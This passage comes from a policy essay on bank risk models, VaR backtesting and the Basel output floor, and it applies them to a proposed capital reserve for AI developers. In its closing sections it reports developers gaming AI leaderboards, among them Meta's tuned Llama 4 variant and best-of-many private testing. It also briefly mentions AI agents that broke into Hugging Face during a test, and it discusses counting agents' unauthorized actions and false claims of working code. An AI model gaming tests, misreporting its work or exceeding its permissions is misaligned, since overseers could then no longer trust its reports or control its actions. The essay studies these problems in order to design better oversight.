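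I find the German evidence as a whole hard to explain as innocent error, because the errors were larger where they saved banks more capital. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that banks misreported on purpose. One of their arguments is that stronger auditing would not have changed the results if the mistakes had been honest, but a good auditor can catch honest mistakes too. The studies give clearer evidence of the capital rules' influence on the estimates than of what anyone at the banks intended. For a score-based charge, that influence matters more than intention, because developers can also game a test without meaning to deceive anyone.

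### What the internal models got right

Some studies have found that internal models measured risk better than the rules they replaced. Barakova and Palvia (2014), in *Do banks' internal Basel risk estimates reflect risk?*, used supervisory data on American banks and found that risk weights from internal models were highly correlated with loan performance, while Basel I risk weights were not. Internal models also produced higher capital requirements than Basel I, especially for assets recently under stress, such as mortgages. These results may make the models look better than they were, because American banks had to run them alongside the old rules for a while before the estimates affected their capital requirements.

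Having to build internal models may also have led banks to manage their loans better. Cucinelli, Di Battista and colleagues (2018), in *Credit risk in European banks*, studied 177 Western European banks from 2008 to 2015. Credit risk rose as the economy slowed, but banks with internal models contained the increase better than banks under the standardised approach. The models seem to have helped outsiders too. Bruno, Marino and Nocera found that analysts forecast a bank's earnings more accurately, and disagreed less, when the bank relied more on internal models.

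The most recent evidence helps reconcile these findings with the German ones. Bruno, Corielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights*, compared European banks' risk weights with the riskiness of their assets as implied by share prices. The two were unrelated among banks in general, but banks with internal models did tend to have higher risk weights when their assets were riskier by this measure. The link was stronger where banks used the models more, and it held even for banks that were relatively short of capital. Bruno and colleagues conclude that internal models may lower risk weights overall and still make them more informative about which banks are riskier.

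*Banks' credit loss forecasts*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, similarly reports that banks that expected higher losses than their peers generally had higher losses. The forecasts were more likely to be too optimistic after high profits or rapid credit growth.

Banks that were short of capital tended to understate risk more, so a regulator could not correct the understatement by raising every bank's capital requirement by the same proportion. If all banks had understated risk equally, their ranking would have been correct and a proportional increase would have worked. Suppose two banks hold identical loans, and each bank should need $8 billion of capital for them. The stronger bank reports honestly, while the weaker one understates its risk, so its requirement is only $6 billion. Raising both requirements by a seventh would restore the intended total of $16 billion,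 but the honest bank would then need $9.1 billion and the weaker bank only $6.9 billion.

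## Does checking forecasts against losses keep reports truthful?

A regulator could check each bank's forecasts against what happened and raise the requirement only for the banks that were wrong. For loans this takes years, because few borrowers default in any one year. But a bank's traders, who buy and sell bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives, make or lose money every day, so the regulator can compare each day's loss with the forecast for that day. Trading should therefore be one of the easiest places for checking to keep self-reported numbers truthful.

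### How backtesting works

The forecast is called value-at-risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how much larger those losses could be. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception, and backtesting means counting the exceptions.

Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count the days, out of about 250 trading days, when a bank's loss exceeds its one-day value-at-risk (VaR) forecast. An accurate model should produce two or three such days. The bank's capital requirement for trading is normally its average ten-day VaR over the past 60 days, times a multiplier that depends on the count.

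The last column below shows the extra capital for a bank that needs $1,667 million in the green zone. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, calculate that $1,667 million was the average charge among their sample of large banks in 2008, equal to about 4% of the banks' core capital or half of their dividends.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Extra capital for the example bank |
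|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | None |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $222 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $278 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $361 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $417 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $472 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $556 million |

The yellow zone exists because no single cut-off separates good models from bad ones. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions by chance alone. A model whose forecast is exceeded on 3% of days, instead of 1%, has a 12.8% chance of staying in the green zone. If daily results follow a normal distribution, that model's forecasts are 19% too low. In the yellow zone, the bank can therefore try to persuade its supervisor that the model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is automatic, and the supervisor can also withdraw permission to use the model.

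### What an extra exception costs

The fifth exception raises the example bank's capital requirement by $222 million, while the sixth adds only another $56 million. If shareholders expect a return six percentage points higher than lenders do, as in the earlier loan example, the fifth exception costs the bank about $13 million a year.

If the bank reports a VaR 20% below the truth, its requirement falls by $333 million, which saves it $20 million a year. With normally distributed results, it should have about eight exceptions a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75. Its requirement goes back up to $1,667 million, the same as if it had reported the true VaR. This is roughly what the Basel Committee intended, since it chose increases that would bring an inaccurate model back up to the 99% standard.

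So the formula ends the saving but does not recover what the bank saved while the exceptions were accumulating. The bank pays more than an honest bank only if it corrects its forecasts, because it then needs $2,084 million until the old exceptions drop out of the count. Most of the deterrent must therefore come from the supervisor's questions, the work of defending the model and the risk of losing permission to use it.

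### Banks with less capital had more exceptions

Begley and colleagues collected VaR figures and exceptions from the public filings of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. This gave them 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter.

The number of exceptions is a better measure of understated risk than most. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only 1% of days. Unusual assets alone can therefore explain a low risk weight but not a high number of exceptions.

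On average, the banks' forecasts look honest. The banks had 0.54 exceptions a quarter, compared with the 0.63 that an accurate model should produce over 63 trading days. But the rate changed greatly over time. The banks had only 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, which suggests that they were overstating their risk, then 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

Volatile markets explain some of the jump during the crisis, so the researchers compared each bank with itself at other times and with other banks in the same quarter. A bank whose equity (shareholders' money as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during it. The researchers roughly estimated that such a bank was understating its VaR by about 20%. The link was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and at banks whose share price had just fallen. It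 was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

This fits banks' incentives, since understating risk saves capital today and any penalty comes months later. A bank that is desperate for capital now may expect to raise it more cheaply by then. An AI developer that is running out of money or trying to release before a rival could make the same calculation.

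A poor model could produce the same pattern if it happened to fail when losses were reducing the bank's equity. To test this, the researchers used the jump in penalties at the fifth exception. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters could expect to stay in the green zone and had a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight could expect to end up in the yellow zone, where another exception would raise its penalty by less. The incentive therefore changes sharply between three exceptions and four, while model quality should not.

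The first group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and the second averaged 2.38. Among banks with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. Low equity was also associated with a larger increase in exceptions in the second group, although that result was only marginally significant in the full sample (*p* = 0.06).

This test is less convincing than the main result. Only 24 observations fell in the yellow group, and a bank that has just had four exceptions may have a model that adjusts slowly to turbulent markets. It would then have more exceptions even if it weren't trying to save capital. The link with equity, measured within banks and within quarters, is harder to explain by slow models.

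### Softer choices inside an approved model

A bank can report a lower VaR without falsifying anything, because it can defend different choices about how many years of prices to use when estimating volatility. Many banks use the past one to three years. Suppose a market's daily volatility was 1% for two years and then 2% for the most recent year. A model that uses only the last year will estimate volatility at 2%, while one that weights all three years equally will estimate it at 1.4% and produce a VaR about 29% lower.

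In *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) collected data on such choices by hand. Reported risk varied systematically with a bank's simulation method, its holding period and the amount of past data it used. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk to the regulator but had higher actual risk, so the lower reported risk was not simply due to safer banks choosing methods that suited them.

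Penalties do not seem to push banks strongly towards better models. Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, tracked when 19 banks revised their models between 2002 and 2016. Penalties made banks only slightly more likely to report switching to a model that required more capital, and the new models performed worse afterwards. When the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks reported less risk and had more exceptions.

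Sizova also warns that Basel III, the reforms after the financial crisis, halves the penalties. The amounts added to the multiplier do fall by half, but so does the starting multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, according to the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*. A fifth exception raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.7, an increase of 13%, which is the same percentage as the earlier increase from 3 to 3.4. The penalty is therefore as large as before in proportion to the bank's requirement.

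### The London Whale

The best-known example of a model change that made risk look smaller happened at JPMorgan. In early 2012 Bruno Iksil, a trader in the bank's Chief Investment Office, held large positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. His positions were so large that other traders called him the London Whale.

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the office exceeded its own VaR limit in January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Staff argued that the existing model overstated the risk, and the bank adopted a new one at the end of the month. The office's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and allowed the traders to take more risk.

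The new model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made the positions look about half as volatile as they were. The bank returned to the old model in May. The positions eventually lost about $6.2 billion, and American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million.

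The spreadsheet error may have been innocent, but the bank adopted the model in a hurry, when it needed a lower number and the office was under pressure to reduce its risk-weighted assets. People in that position have little reason to look for mistakes that help them.

Backtesting should catch an error of this size. If the old figure was right and results were normally distributed, losses would exceed half of it on about 12% of days, so a fifth exception would occur within about two months. But a test of the whole bank can miss the error, because other traders' profits offset the losses. The current Basel Committee standard therefore also requires tests of each trading desk, and a desk moves to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level.

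Backtesting also depends on an honest record of losses. JPMorgan later cut its reported profit for the first quarter of 2012 by $459 million, after it began to doubt the values the traders had put on their positions.

### The penalty still operates

JPMorgan had two exceptions in each of three consecutive quarters, from the end of 2024 to the middle of 2025. The sixth exception raised its multiplier to 3.5, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, which cites people familiar with the bank who said the increase was automatic. *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* reports that this was the bank's first such penalty in three years. The penalty increased risk-weighted assets by $4.1 billion, which required about $330 million in extra capital at the basic 8% minimum.

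New American tariffs had made markets unusually volatile, so the exceptions do not show that JPMorgan was hiding risk. Exceptions at American banks more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and Bank of America and Goldman now face the same penalty, a higher capital multiplier (Buttle, 2026, *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*).

The count also ignores the size of each loss. *JP Morgan’s VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1* gives the bank's first four losses as 108%, 262%, 154% and 115% of VaR. Each counted as one exception. The worst AI harms could be thousands of times worse than a typical one, so a count would lose much more information there.

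### Failures that are too rare to count

A penalty that depends on a bad outcome has to grow as that outcome becomes rarer. Sizova shows this with a bank that makes an investment of size 1. The true chance of failure is *p*, but the bank reports *q*. For a bank that cares only about its average result, the payoff is

1 − *K*(*q*) − *p* × *T*(*q*)

Here *K* is the capital requirement and *T* is the penalty if the investment fails. The bank will report the truth only if each dollar it saves by slightly lowering its report adds 1/*p* dollars to the penalty, where *p* is the chance of failure. That is $100 if the chance is 1% and $10,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

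For the developer with $20 billion of yearly revenue, each percentage point off its reserve was worth $20 million a year. If it could lower its reserve by one point by understating a disaster risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the penalty after a disaster would have to be $200 billion to cancel out the expected gain. The developer could not pay that much, since it is ten years of revenue.

A regulator could try to catch the understatement before any disaster by counting failures over many trials. Suppose a developer says its model fails once in 10,000 trials, but the true rate might be once in 1,000. The regulator can calculate how many trials it needs to tell these rates apart, using the binomial method that the Basel Committee used for banks.

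| Independent trials | Reject the claim after | Chance of rejecting a true 1 in 10,000 | Chance of accepting a model that fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 failure | 2% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 1 failure | 26% | 5% |
| 6,300 | 3 failures | 3% | 5% |

A bank's supervisor gets 250 trials in a year, and with that many the worse model would usually pass. Keeping both kinds of error at or below 5% takes about 6,300 trials.

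How long it takes to collect 6,300 trials depends on what counts as a trial. If each conversation is a trial, a popular AI model will reach that number very quickly. If the question is whether a model causes a catastrophe in a given year, each trial is a year of one model's use. Even with 20 models in use at once, the regulator would have to wait 315 years, and at the higher failure rate it would expect about six catastrophes in that time.

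### AI failures that a regulator could count

Some AI failures are common enough to backtest. An auditor could draw a random sample of real conversations and count how often the model gave help that the developer's own rules forbid. The auditor could also count how often agents that write software said they had produced working code when the code did not work. For agents that can send emails or spend money, the auditor could use the logs to count how often they did something the user had not permitted.

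A regulator could then copy the bank rule closely. The developer would forecast, for example, that at most 1 in 10,000 agent tasks will include an unauthorized action, and its charge would depend on that forecast. The auditor would check 6,300 random tasks and raise the charge if three or more included one. A developer could not pass this check by tuning its model for a known set of questions, because the sample would come from ordinary use.

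The failures would have to be independent, though. The Basel Committee notes that one sudden change in markets can cause ten exceptions. Similarly, one faulty update to an AI model could cause thousands of failures in a day, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count them as one mistake or thousands.

Reports of incidents and misuse would be harder to use than a random sample. A bank's trading losses appear in its accounts whether or not anyone looks for them, but a developer may never learn that a customer used its model to write a fraudulent email. A charge based on the number of reports would also discourage developers from looking for incidents and misuse, just as a charge on bad test results would discourage them from looking for bad results. The regulator could avoid this by having an outside auditor search equally hard at every developer.

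Counting common failures helps predict rare disasters only when both have the same causes. An agent that often ignores its permissions in small matters is probably more likely to ignore them in a serious one, so a regulator could learn something from counting the small violations. A low rate of forbidden answers across ordinary conversations is much weaker evidence of whether the model would help the one user in a hundred million who is trying to make a virus.

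## What output floors prevent and what they leave

Because backtesting works poorly for loans, regulators compared banks' estimates of credit risk with one another and inspected the models behind them. In 2017 they also agreed on the output floor, which limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models.

### Asking every bank about the same borrowers

The Basel Committee had 32 large banking groups from 13 jurisdictions estimate the risk of the same governments, banks and companies, so differences in their estimates had to come from the banks' methods or their supervisors' practices.

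The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) found that the banks it studied largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky they were. The disagreement could move an outlying bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. A bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, for example, has a ratio of 10%. The most lenient models would count the same assets as about $83 billion, for a reported ratio of 12%, and the strictest would count them as $125 billion, for a reported ratio of 8%.

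Most banks were closer together than that. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do not blame Basel*, a defence of the output floor from the Brussels think tank CEPS, report that 22 of the 32 were within one point of the benchmark. There were outliers on both sides, so the exercise is evidence of inconsistency, not of a general bias towards low estimates. The committee also examined supervisory data from more than 100 banks and attributed most of the variation in their risk weights to differences in the assets they held, which the rules intended risk weights to reflect.

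A second comparison covered lending to households and small firms at 35 banks. Average risk weights for mortgages ranged from 5% to 80%, although some of that range reflects real differences between housing markets. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) found that estimated probabilities of default matched actual defaults reasonably well when averaged across banks, but individual banks' estimates were much further off. Some estimates had no empirical support, and some banks justified an estimate for one kind of asset with data about an unrelated kind.

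An AI regulator could copy the first exercise by having every developer run its own safety tests on the same openly available model. That would show which developers had lenient tests, but not which had tuned their own models to pass them.

### Inspecting the models one at a time

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, reviewed the internal models of 65 banks between 2016 and 2021. Its inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations and made more than 5,000 findings (ECB, 2021). Supervisors expected about a third of the findings to have a material impact, according to an ECB newsletter (2021).

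The corrections raised risk-weighted assets for the models under investigation by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic minimum capital requirement of 8%, that increase required €22 billion of extra capital, an average of €110 million per investigation. The banks could keep their models if they fixed them.

So inspection can correct a large understatement in models that banks were already using. But Arnal and Lannoo say that material differences between banks persisted afterwards, which is why they want a floor as well. A deputy head of the French supervisor thinks the review and later repairs have already dealt with the problem, according to Alexander (2026), *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*. The Basel Committee's two comparisons can't settle this disagreement, because both came out before the on-site investigations.

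A review of models could also easily miss one kind of understatement. At the German banks, the understatement appeared mainly in new loans, possibly because staff left out bad news about borrowers. If so, an inspector might find nothing wrong with the model.

### How the floor works

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights when their own models set their capital requirements. It also accepts that some risks, such as loans that hardly ever default, are impossible to model reliably. The reforms therefore set minimum values for the probability of default and other estimates, and abolished internal models for some risks, including a bank's shareholdings. For what remained, the committee added the output floor:

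*RWA* = max(*M*, 0.725 × *S*)

Here *M* is the bank's risk-weighted assets calculated with the models its supervisor has approved, and *S* is the figure calculated with the standardised approaches alone. The larger amount counts. The table gives the committee's example.

| Type of risk | With models | Standardised | 72.5% of standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 62 | 124 | 89.9 |
| Market | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
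| Operational | 12 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Total | 76 | 140 | 101.5 |

This bank must use 101.5. At 8%, it needs 8.12 of capital, compared with 6.08 under its models and 11.2 under the standardised approaches. A floor binds when it is higher than the modelled figure, as it is here.

The floor applies only to the total. In the example, credit risk falls 27.9 short of its share of the floor, but operational risk exceeds its share by 3.3 and makes up part of the gap. A bank with cautious estimates in one business therefore has more room for optimistic ones in another.

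### Could a cruder requirement make banks more honest?

The floor limits what a bank gains from a low estimate. A limit could also make the estimates more truthful, according to an argument made before the financial reforms. *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (Blum, 2008) studied capital requirements that depend on the risk a bank reports. It argued that if supervisors have trouble identifying or punishing dishonest banks, truthful reporting may require a second minimum that ignores reported risk.

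Blum gives two reasons. The first is that limited liability lets shareholders hand a failed bank to its creditors and lose only what they have put in, which is something like holding a put option. The option is worth more when they have less money in the bank, and understating risk lets them keep less in it. A fixed capital minimum makes the option less valuable. The second reason is that a bank with more capital has more to lose, so supervisors can impose a larger penalty when they catch it understating risk.

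Suppose an honest report would require a bank to have $10 billion of capital, while a false one would require only $4 billion. If shareholders expect a return six percentage points higher than lenders do, the false report saves $360 million a year. Suppose the supervisor also has a 5% chance each year of catching the bank, and could then take all of the shareholders' capital. The expected penalty is $200 million a year, so lying is profitable. With a fixed minimum of $7 billion, the saving falls to $180 million and the expected penalty rises to $350 million, so lying is no longer profitable. If the bank lied anyway and its loans lost $9 billion, people other than shareholders would bear $2 billion of the loss, instead of $5 billion without the minimum.

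The drawback is that even a bank that really was safe enough to need only $4 billion would have to find the extra $3 billion.

Basel III includes a requirement of the kind Blum had in mind, a leverage ratio that requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, however safe they are. The risk-based minimum for the same kind of capital is 6% of risk-weighted assets, so the leverage ratio is the stricter rule for a bank whose average risk weight is below 50%.

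The argument applies only partly to the output floor. Standardised weights don't depend on most of the results from a bank's models, so a bank with 140 of standardised assets can't get below 101.5 by reporting less risk. That keeps capital in the bank, which both of Blum's reasons require. But a bank can lower its floor by moving into assets whose standardised weight is too low for their true risk, which would gain it nothing under a leverage ratio. Some standardised weights also depend on information from the bank, such as the size of a mortgage compared with the value of the house.

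### What a bank can still gain

A bank whose modelled figure is above the floor can still save capital by understating risk. In the German study, loans under the standardised approach had an average risk weight of 61.6%, which would put a 72.5% floor at 44.7%. The loans whose estimates set capital requirements had an average risk weight of 49%, although they defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. On those averages, the floor would not have raised capital requirements. This is only a rough check, because the two averages come from different loans and some banks would have been below the floor.

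Where the floor does bind, it creates a different problem. The table shows the capital needed for one more $1 million loan to a company with no credit rating, using the same assumptions as the earlier loan examples.

| Company's probability of default | Bank's own model sets the requirement | Floor binds | Floor binds, with temporary EU relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $35,000 | $58,000 | $38,000 |
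| 0.5% | $56,000 | $58,000 | $38,000 |
| 1% | $74,000 | $58,000 | $58,000 |

The third column shows that a bank where the floor binds needs the same capital to lend to any of the three companies. The bank therefore has a reason to prefer the riskiest, as under Basel I. It even needs less capital for that loan than its own model would require. The incentive lasts until the bank has made enough risky loans to lift its modelled total above the floor.

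Banks complain because an honest bank that lends to a very safe company needs $23,000 more capital than it would under its own model, as the first row shows. In response, the EU is letting banks use a standardised weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company until the end of 2032, if they estimate its probability of default at no more than 0.5%, according to Arnal and Lannoo.

The relief solves the safe-company problem by relying again on banks' own risk estimates. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank that lowers its estimate for a borrower from 0.51% to 0.5% will need about $20,000 less capital for a $1 million loan. This puts a threshold based on banks' own estimates inside the floor, which was supposed to limit what banks gain from those estimates. The bank must still persuade its supervisor that its model is sound, but the German banks' estimates were least accurate for these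 safe-looking borrowers.

### The dispute over the floor in December 2026

The EU is raising its floor in steps. These amounts are for the bank in the Basel example, whose models produce 76, and they exclude the temporary relief.

| Year | Floor | Floor for the example bank | Figure that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 70 | 76 |
| 2026 | 55% | 77 | 77 |
| 2027 | 60% | 84 | 84 |
| 2028 | 65% | 91 | 91 |
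| 2029 | 70% | 98 | 98 |
| From 2030 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 101.5 |

The floor had no effect on this bank in 2025 and almost none in 2026, even though its models cut its risk-weighted assets nearly in half. It is therefore early to look for evidence that the floor has made banks' reports more honest. The full floor would have a much larger effect, adding about €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 2033, or 8% on average, according to *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025).

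Banks want to soften the floor before then. The European Banking Federation has asked the European Commission to extend the temporary relief, to apply the floor only to whole banking groups and not also to each subsidiary, and, with less emphasis, to lower the floor from 72.5%. The German banks' association (Bankenverband) also wants the relief extended quickly, and lists this under "Quick Fix" in *Competitiveness in the banking sector* (2026). Walker (2026) reports in *Rewriting the output floor* that making the relief permanent would reduce requirements more by 2033 than the other options under discussion.

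The French supervisor wants permanent changes to the EU's output floor, while its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting the push for capital relief, according to Wilkes (2026) in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*.

Arnal and Lannoo defend the output floor. They argue that the capital shortfall under the full rules is small across the sector, and that there is no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area. In their view, much of the complaint is about losing an opportunity for regulatory arbitrage that some banks had come to rely on. They also warn that lawmakers could erode the floor through a series of exceptions that each look reasonable. Their preferred concession is to stop supervisors from requiring a bank to hold extra capital twice for the same weakness in its models, once through the floor and again through an individual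 add-on.

The European Commission has not decided. Its *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) commits the EU to the Basel standards but expresses concern about major countries that depart from them. Its *Questions and answers on the Report* says the Commission will assess the floor's impact and examine the relief for mortgages and unrated companies. The European Banking Authority, which helps write the EU's banking rules, aims to advise on revisions before the end of the year, according to Wilkes (2026) in *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*. Legislative proposals are due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Berrigan (2026), the Commission's director-general for financial services.

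Britain has delayed its version until 1 January 2027, and until 2028 for market risk. According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, the phase-in was still expected to end on 1 January 2030.

In March 2026, the United States proposed a different solution, under which its largest banks would stop using internal models to set capital for credit and operational risk. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) describes this as a rejection of the floor that leaves the EU with difficult decisions. Arnal and Lannoo reply that the US plan gives the EU no reason to relax its own floor, because a bank can't use a model to hide credit risk if the model is no longer used to set capital.

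They are more worried about trading, where American banks would keep their models. In some cases, a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use the standardised figure when it was lower than the modelled one. If the model gave 4 and the standardised approach gave 3, the bank could use 3. A floor makes a bank use the higher figure, so this option would turn the standardised approach from a minimum into a maximum.

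### A floor under the developer's reserve

Suppose the standard reserve for the developer with $20 billion of revenue is $4 billion, and a good safety score would cut it to $2 billion. With a 72.5% floor, the reserve could not fall below $2.9 billion. The developer would free $1.1 billion instead of $2 billion, so the yearly gain from the good score would fall from about $200 million to about $110 million.

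That would end some expensive gaming, such as maintaining a special version of the model for tests for $150 million a year. But it would also end the safety programme from the earlier example, which cost the same.

On a sliding scale, the floor could reduce safety work more than gaming, because a limit on the reward eliminates the most expensive ways of earning it first, and safety work can cost more than gaming. In the earlier example, each point off the reserve saved $20 million a year, gaming cost $1 million a point, and the first two pieces of safety work cost $8 million and $16 million. Suppose gaming can take off at most six points. Without a floor, the reserve can fall from 20% of revenue to 10%, so the developer games six points and still has a reason to do the first two pieces of safety work. With the floor, the reserve can fall only to 14.5%, so the developer games all 5.5 points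 and does no safety work to reduce its reserve.

The result can reverse if gaming displaces safety work. The table below uses the earlier model of the developer's choice, which covered both cases, with a charge of 1 and gaming that raises the score three times as much as real effort. In the model, the floor means that the developer saves nothing more once its score reaches 5.

| | Real effort, no charge | Real effort, charge without floor | Real effort, charge with floor |
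|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming displaces safety work (*θ* = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Gaming doesn't displace it (*θ* = 0) | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

In the first row, gaming falls by about half, from 2.67 to 1.36, and in the second it falls from 3 to 1.2. A floor therefore prevents most of the damage where the charge would backfire, but it also removes more than half of the benefit where the charge would work. A regulator that doesn't know which case applies could treat the floor as insurance.

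Blum's argument about penalties partly applies to developers too. Suppose the regulator has a 5% chance each year of catching a developer that falsifies its results, and may then confiscate the reserve. Without a floor, the developer gains $200 million from falsifying and faces an expected penalty of $100 million a year. With a floor, the gain falls to $110 million and the expected penalty rises to $145 million. But the regulator could hardly confiscate the reserve of a developer that had only submitted the best of ten versions of its model, since that breaks no rule. The argument about limited liability is weaker still for the largest disasters, whose damage would far exceed the reserve with or without a floor.

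### What a standard charge could rest on

A floor needs a standard charge that the developer can't reduce by scoring well. Banking has a precedent in its rules for operational risk, which covers losses from misconduct, failed systems and outside events. AI harms resemble these losses more than they resemble loan defaults. Banks could once model this risk themselves. After banks had paid large fines for misconduct for years, the Basel Committee concluded that such losses were hard to predict with internal models, and replaced all the existing methods with one formula. The capital requirement rises with a measure of the bank's income, and in the committee's version it also depends on the bank's losses over the past ten years.

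Revenue would be the simplest base for AI as well, because auditors already check it. A developer could still shift sales to an affiliate in another country, or earn money from advertising or consulting that the rule did not count. The larger weakness is that a dangerous model may earn little revenue, because its developer gives it away or keeps it for its own research. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while working for customers.

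A charge based on the computing power used in training, a measure already in California's law, would cover models that have no customers. Chips and electricity are hard to hide, but a developer could use less computing in training by teaching a small model from a larger one's answers, or by letting the finished model spend longer on each question. Better methods would also reduce the charge. If they halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a charge proportional to computing would fall by seven-eighths in three years for an equally dangerous model. The regulator would have to exempt computing used for safety tests to avoid discouraging them, but the exemption would give developers a reason to label ordinary training as safety work.

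The number of users is a reasonable guide to common harms such as bad medical advice, which grow with use, but a poor guide to rare disasters, which a single user can be enough to cause. Developers could also keep the number down by selling through other companies and counting each company as one user. A customer that runs thousands of agents would count the same as a person who asks for recipes.

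Capability tiers, such as Chatwell's, would track the danger most closely. But if capability tests decide the tier, a developer can lower its standard charge by making its model look weak. The floor would then depend on a score the developer can influence, just as the EU's relief makes the standardised figure depend on the bank's own estimate. The regulator could instead define tiers by things it can observe, such as whether the developer sells agents that spend money or run code without asking. This is closer to standardised bank rules, which sort loans by type of borrower. Developers would presumably redesign or rename products near the boundaries, but they would have to do so publicly.

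A regulator could make evasion harder by calculating the reserve in two ways and requiring the larger amount. Suppose the standard reserve is 20% of revenue or 40% of yearly spending on computing. The $20 billion developer would need $4 billion under the revenue rule, and the same under the computing rule if it spent $10 billion on computing. A laboratory with $100 million of revenue and $3 billion of computing costs would need $20 million under the revenue rule but $1.2 billion under the computing rule. To reduce its reserve, a developer would have to cut both its sales and its computing, which is difficult without shrinking the business.

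Even then, the percentages would be guesses. Bank regulators can check standardised weights against long records of loan defaults, while the 20% in the running example comes from Chatwell's illustrative table. If a model's risk justified a reserve of $8 billion, a 72.5% floor on a $4 billion standard would guarantee only $2.9 billion, or 36% of the reserve needed.

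## Have AI developers tuned models to tests that mattered to them?

There is no score-based charge to study, so the closest evidence on AI companies comes from tests that brought developers publicity, customers or permission to release a model. Some developers responded by changing the model that people use, and others changed only what the test measured.

### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

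LMArena, previously called Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. A statistical formula turns the votes into a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents. The leaderboard does not test safety, but a high rank brings press coverage and customers.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena's leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta disclosed this in small print. LMArena later ranked the released version 32nd. It tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta said it experiments with many custom versions. The disclosure makes this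 less deceptive, but it is still gaming, because the tuning that raised the score did not improve the model people could use.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 243 models from 42 providers and found that LMArena let a few large developers test versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard just before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

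The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to test how much this choice can raise a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so luck easily explains the 17-point difference. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above a typical one. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

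A fresh round of votes after release would remove the luck, but not the effect of tuning. Developers can also train on the requests users send to each private version. In one experiment, the researchers trained one model without any leaderboard data and another with 70% leaderboard data. On a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, the first model won 23.5% of comparisons and the second won 49.9%. The second model did little better than the first on other tasks.

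LMArena disputed the study, saying that it contained factual errors, that every developer was welcome to submit more versions, and that a developer that chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly. This answers the complaint about favouritism better than the complaint that picking the best of many versions inflates scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models on the leaderboard. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gain from private testing (about 100 points from ten versions in one place, about 50 from twenty in another), so the test with real votes is better evidence.

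### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer may not need to tune its model for a safety test if ordinary progress raises the score. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how often this happened. They combined chat models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best separated the models. Then they calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.

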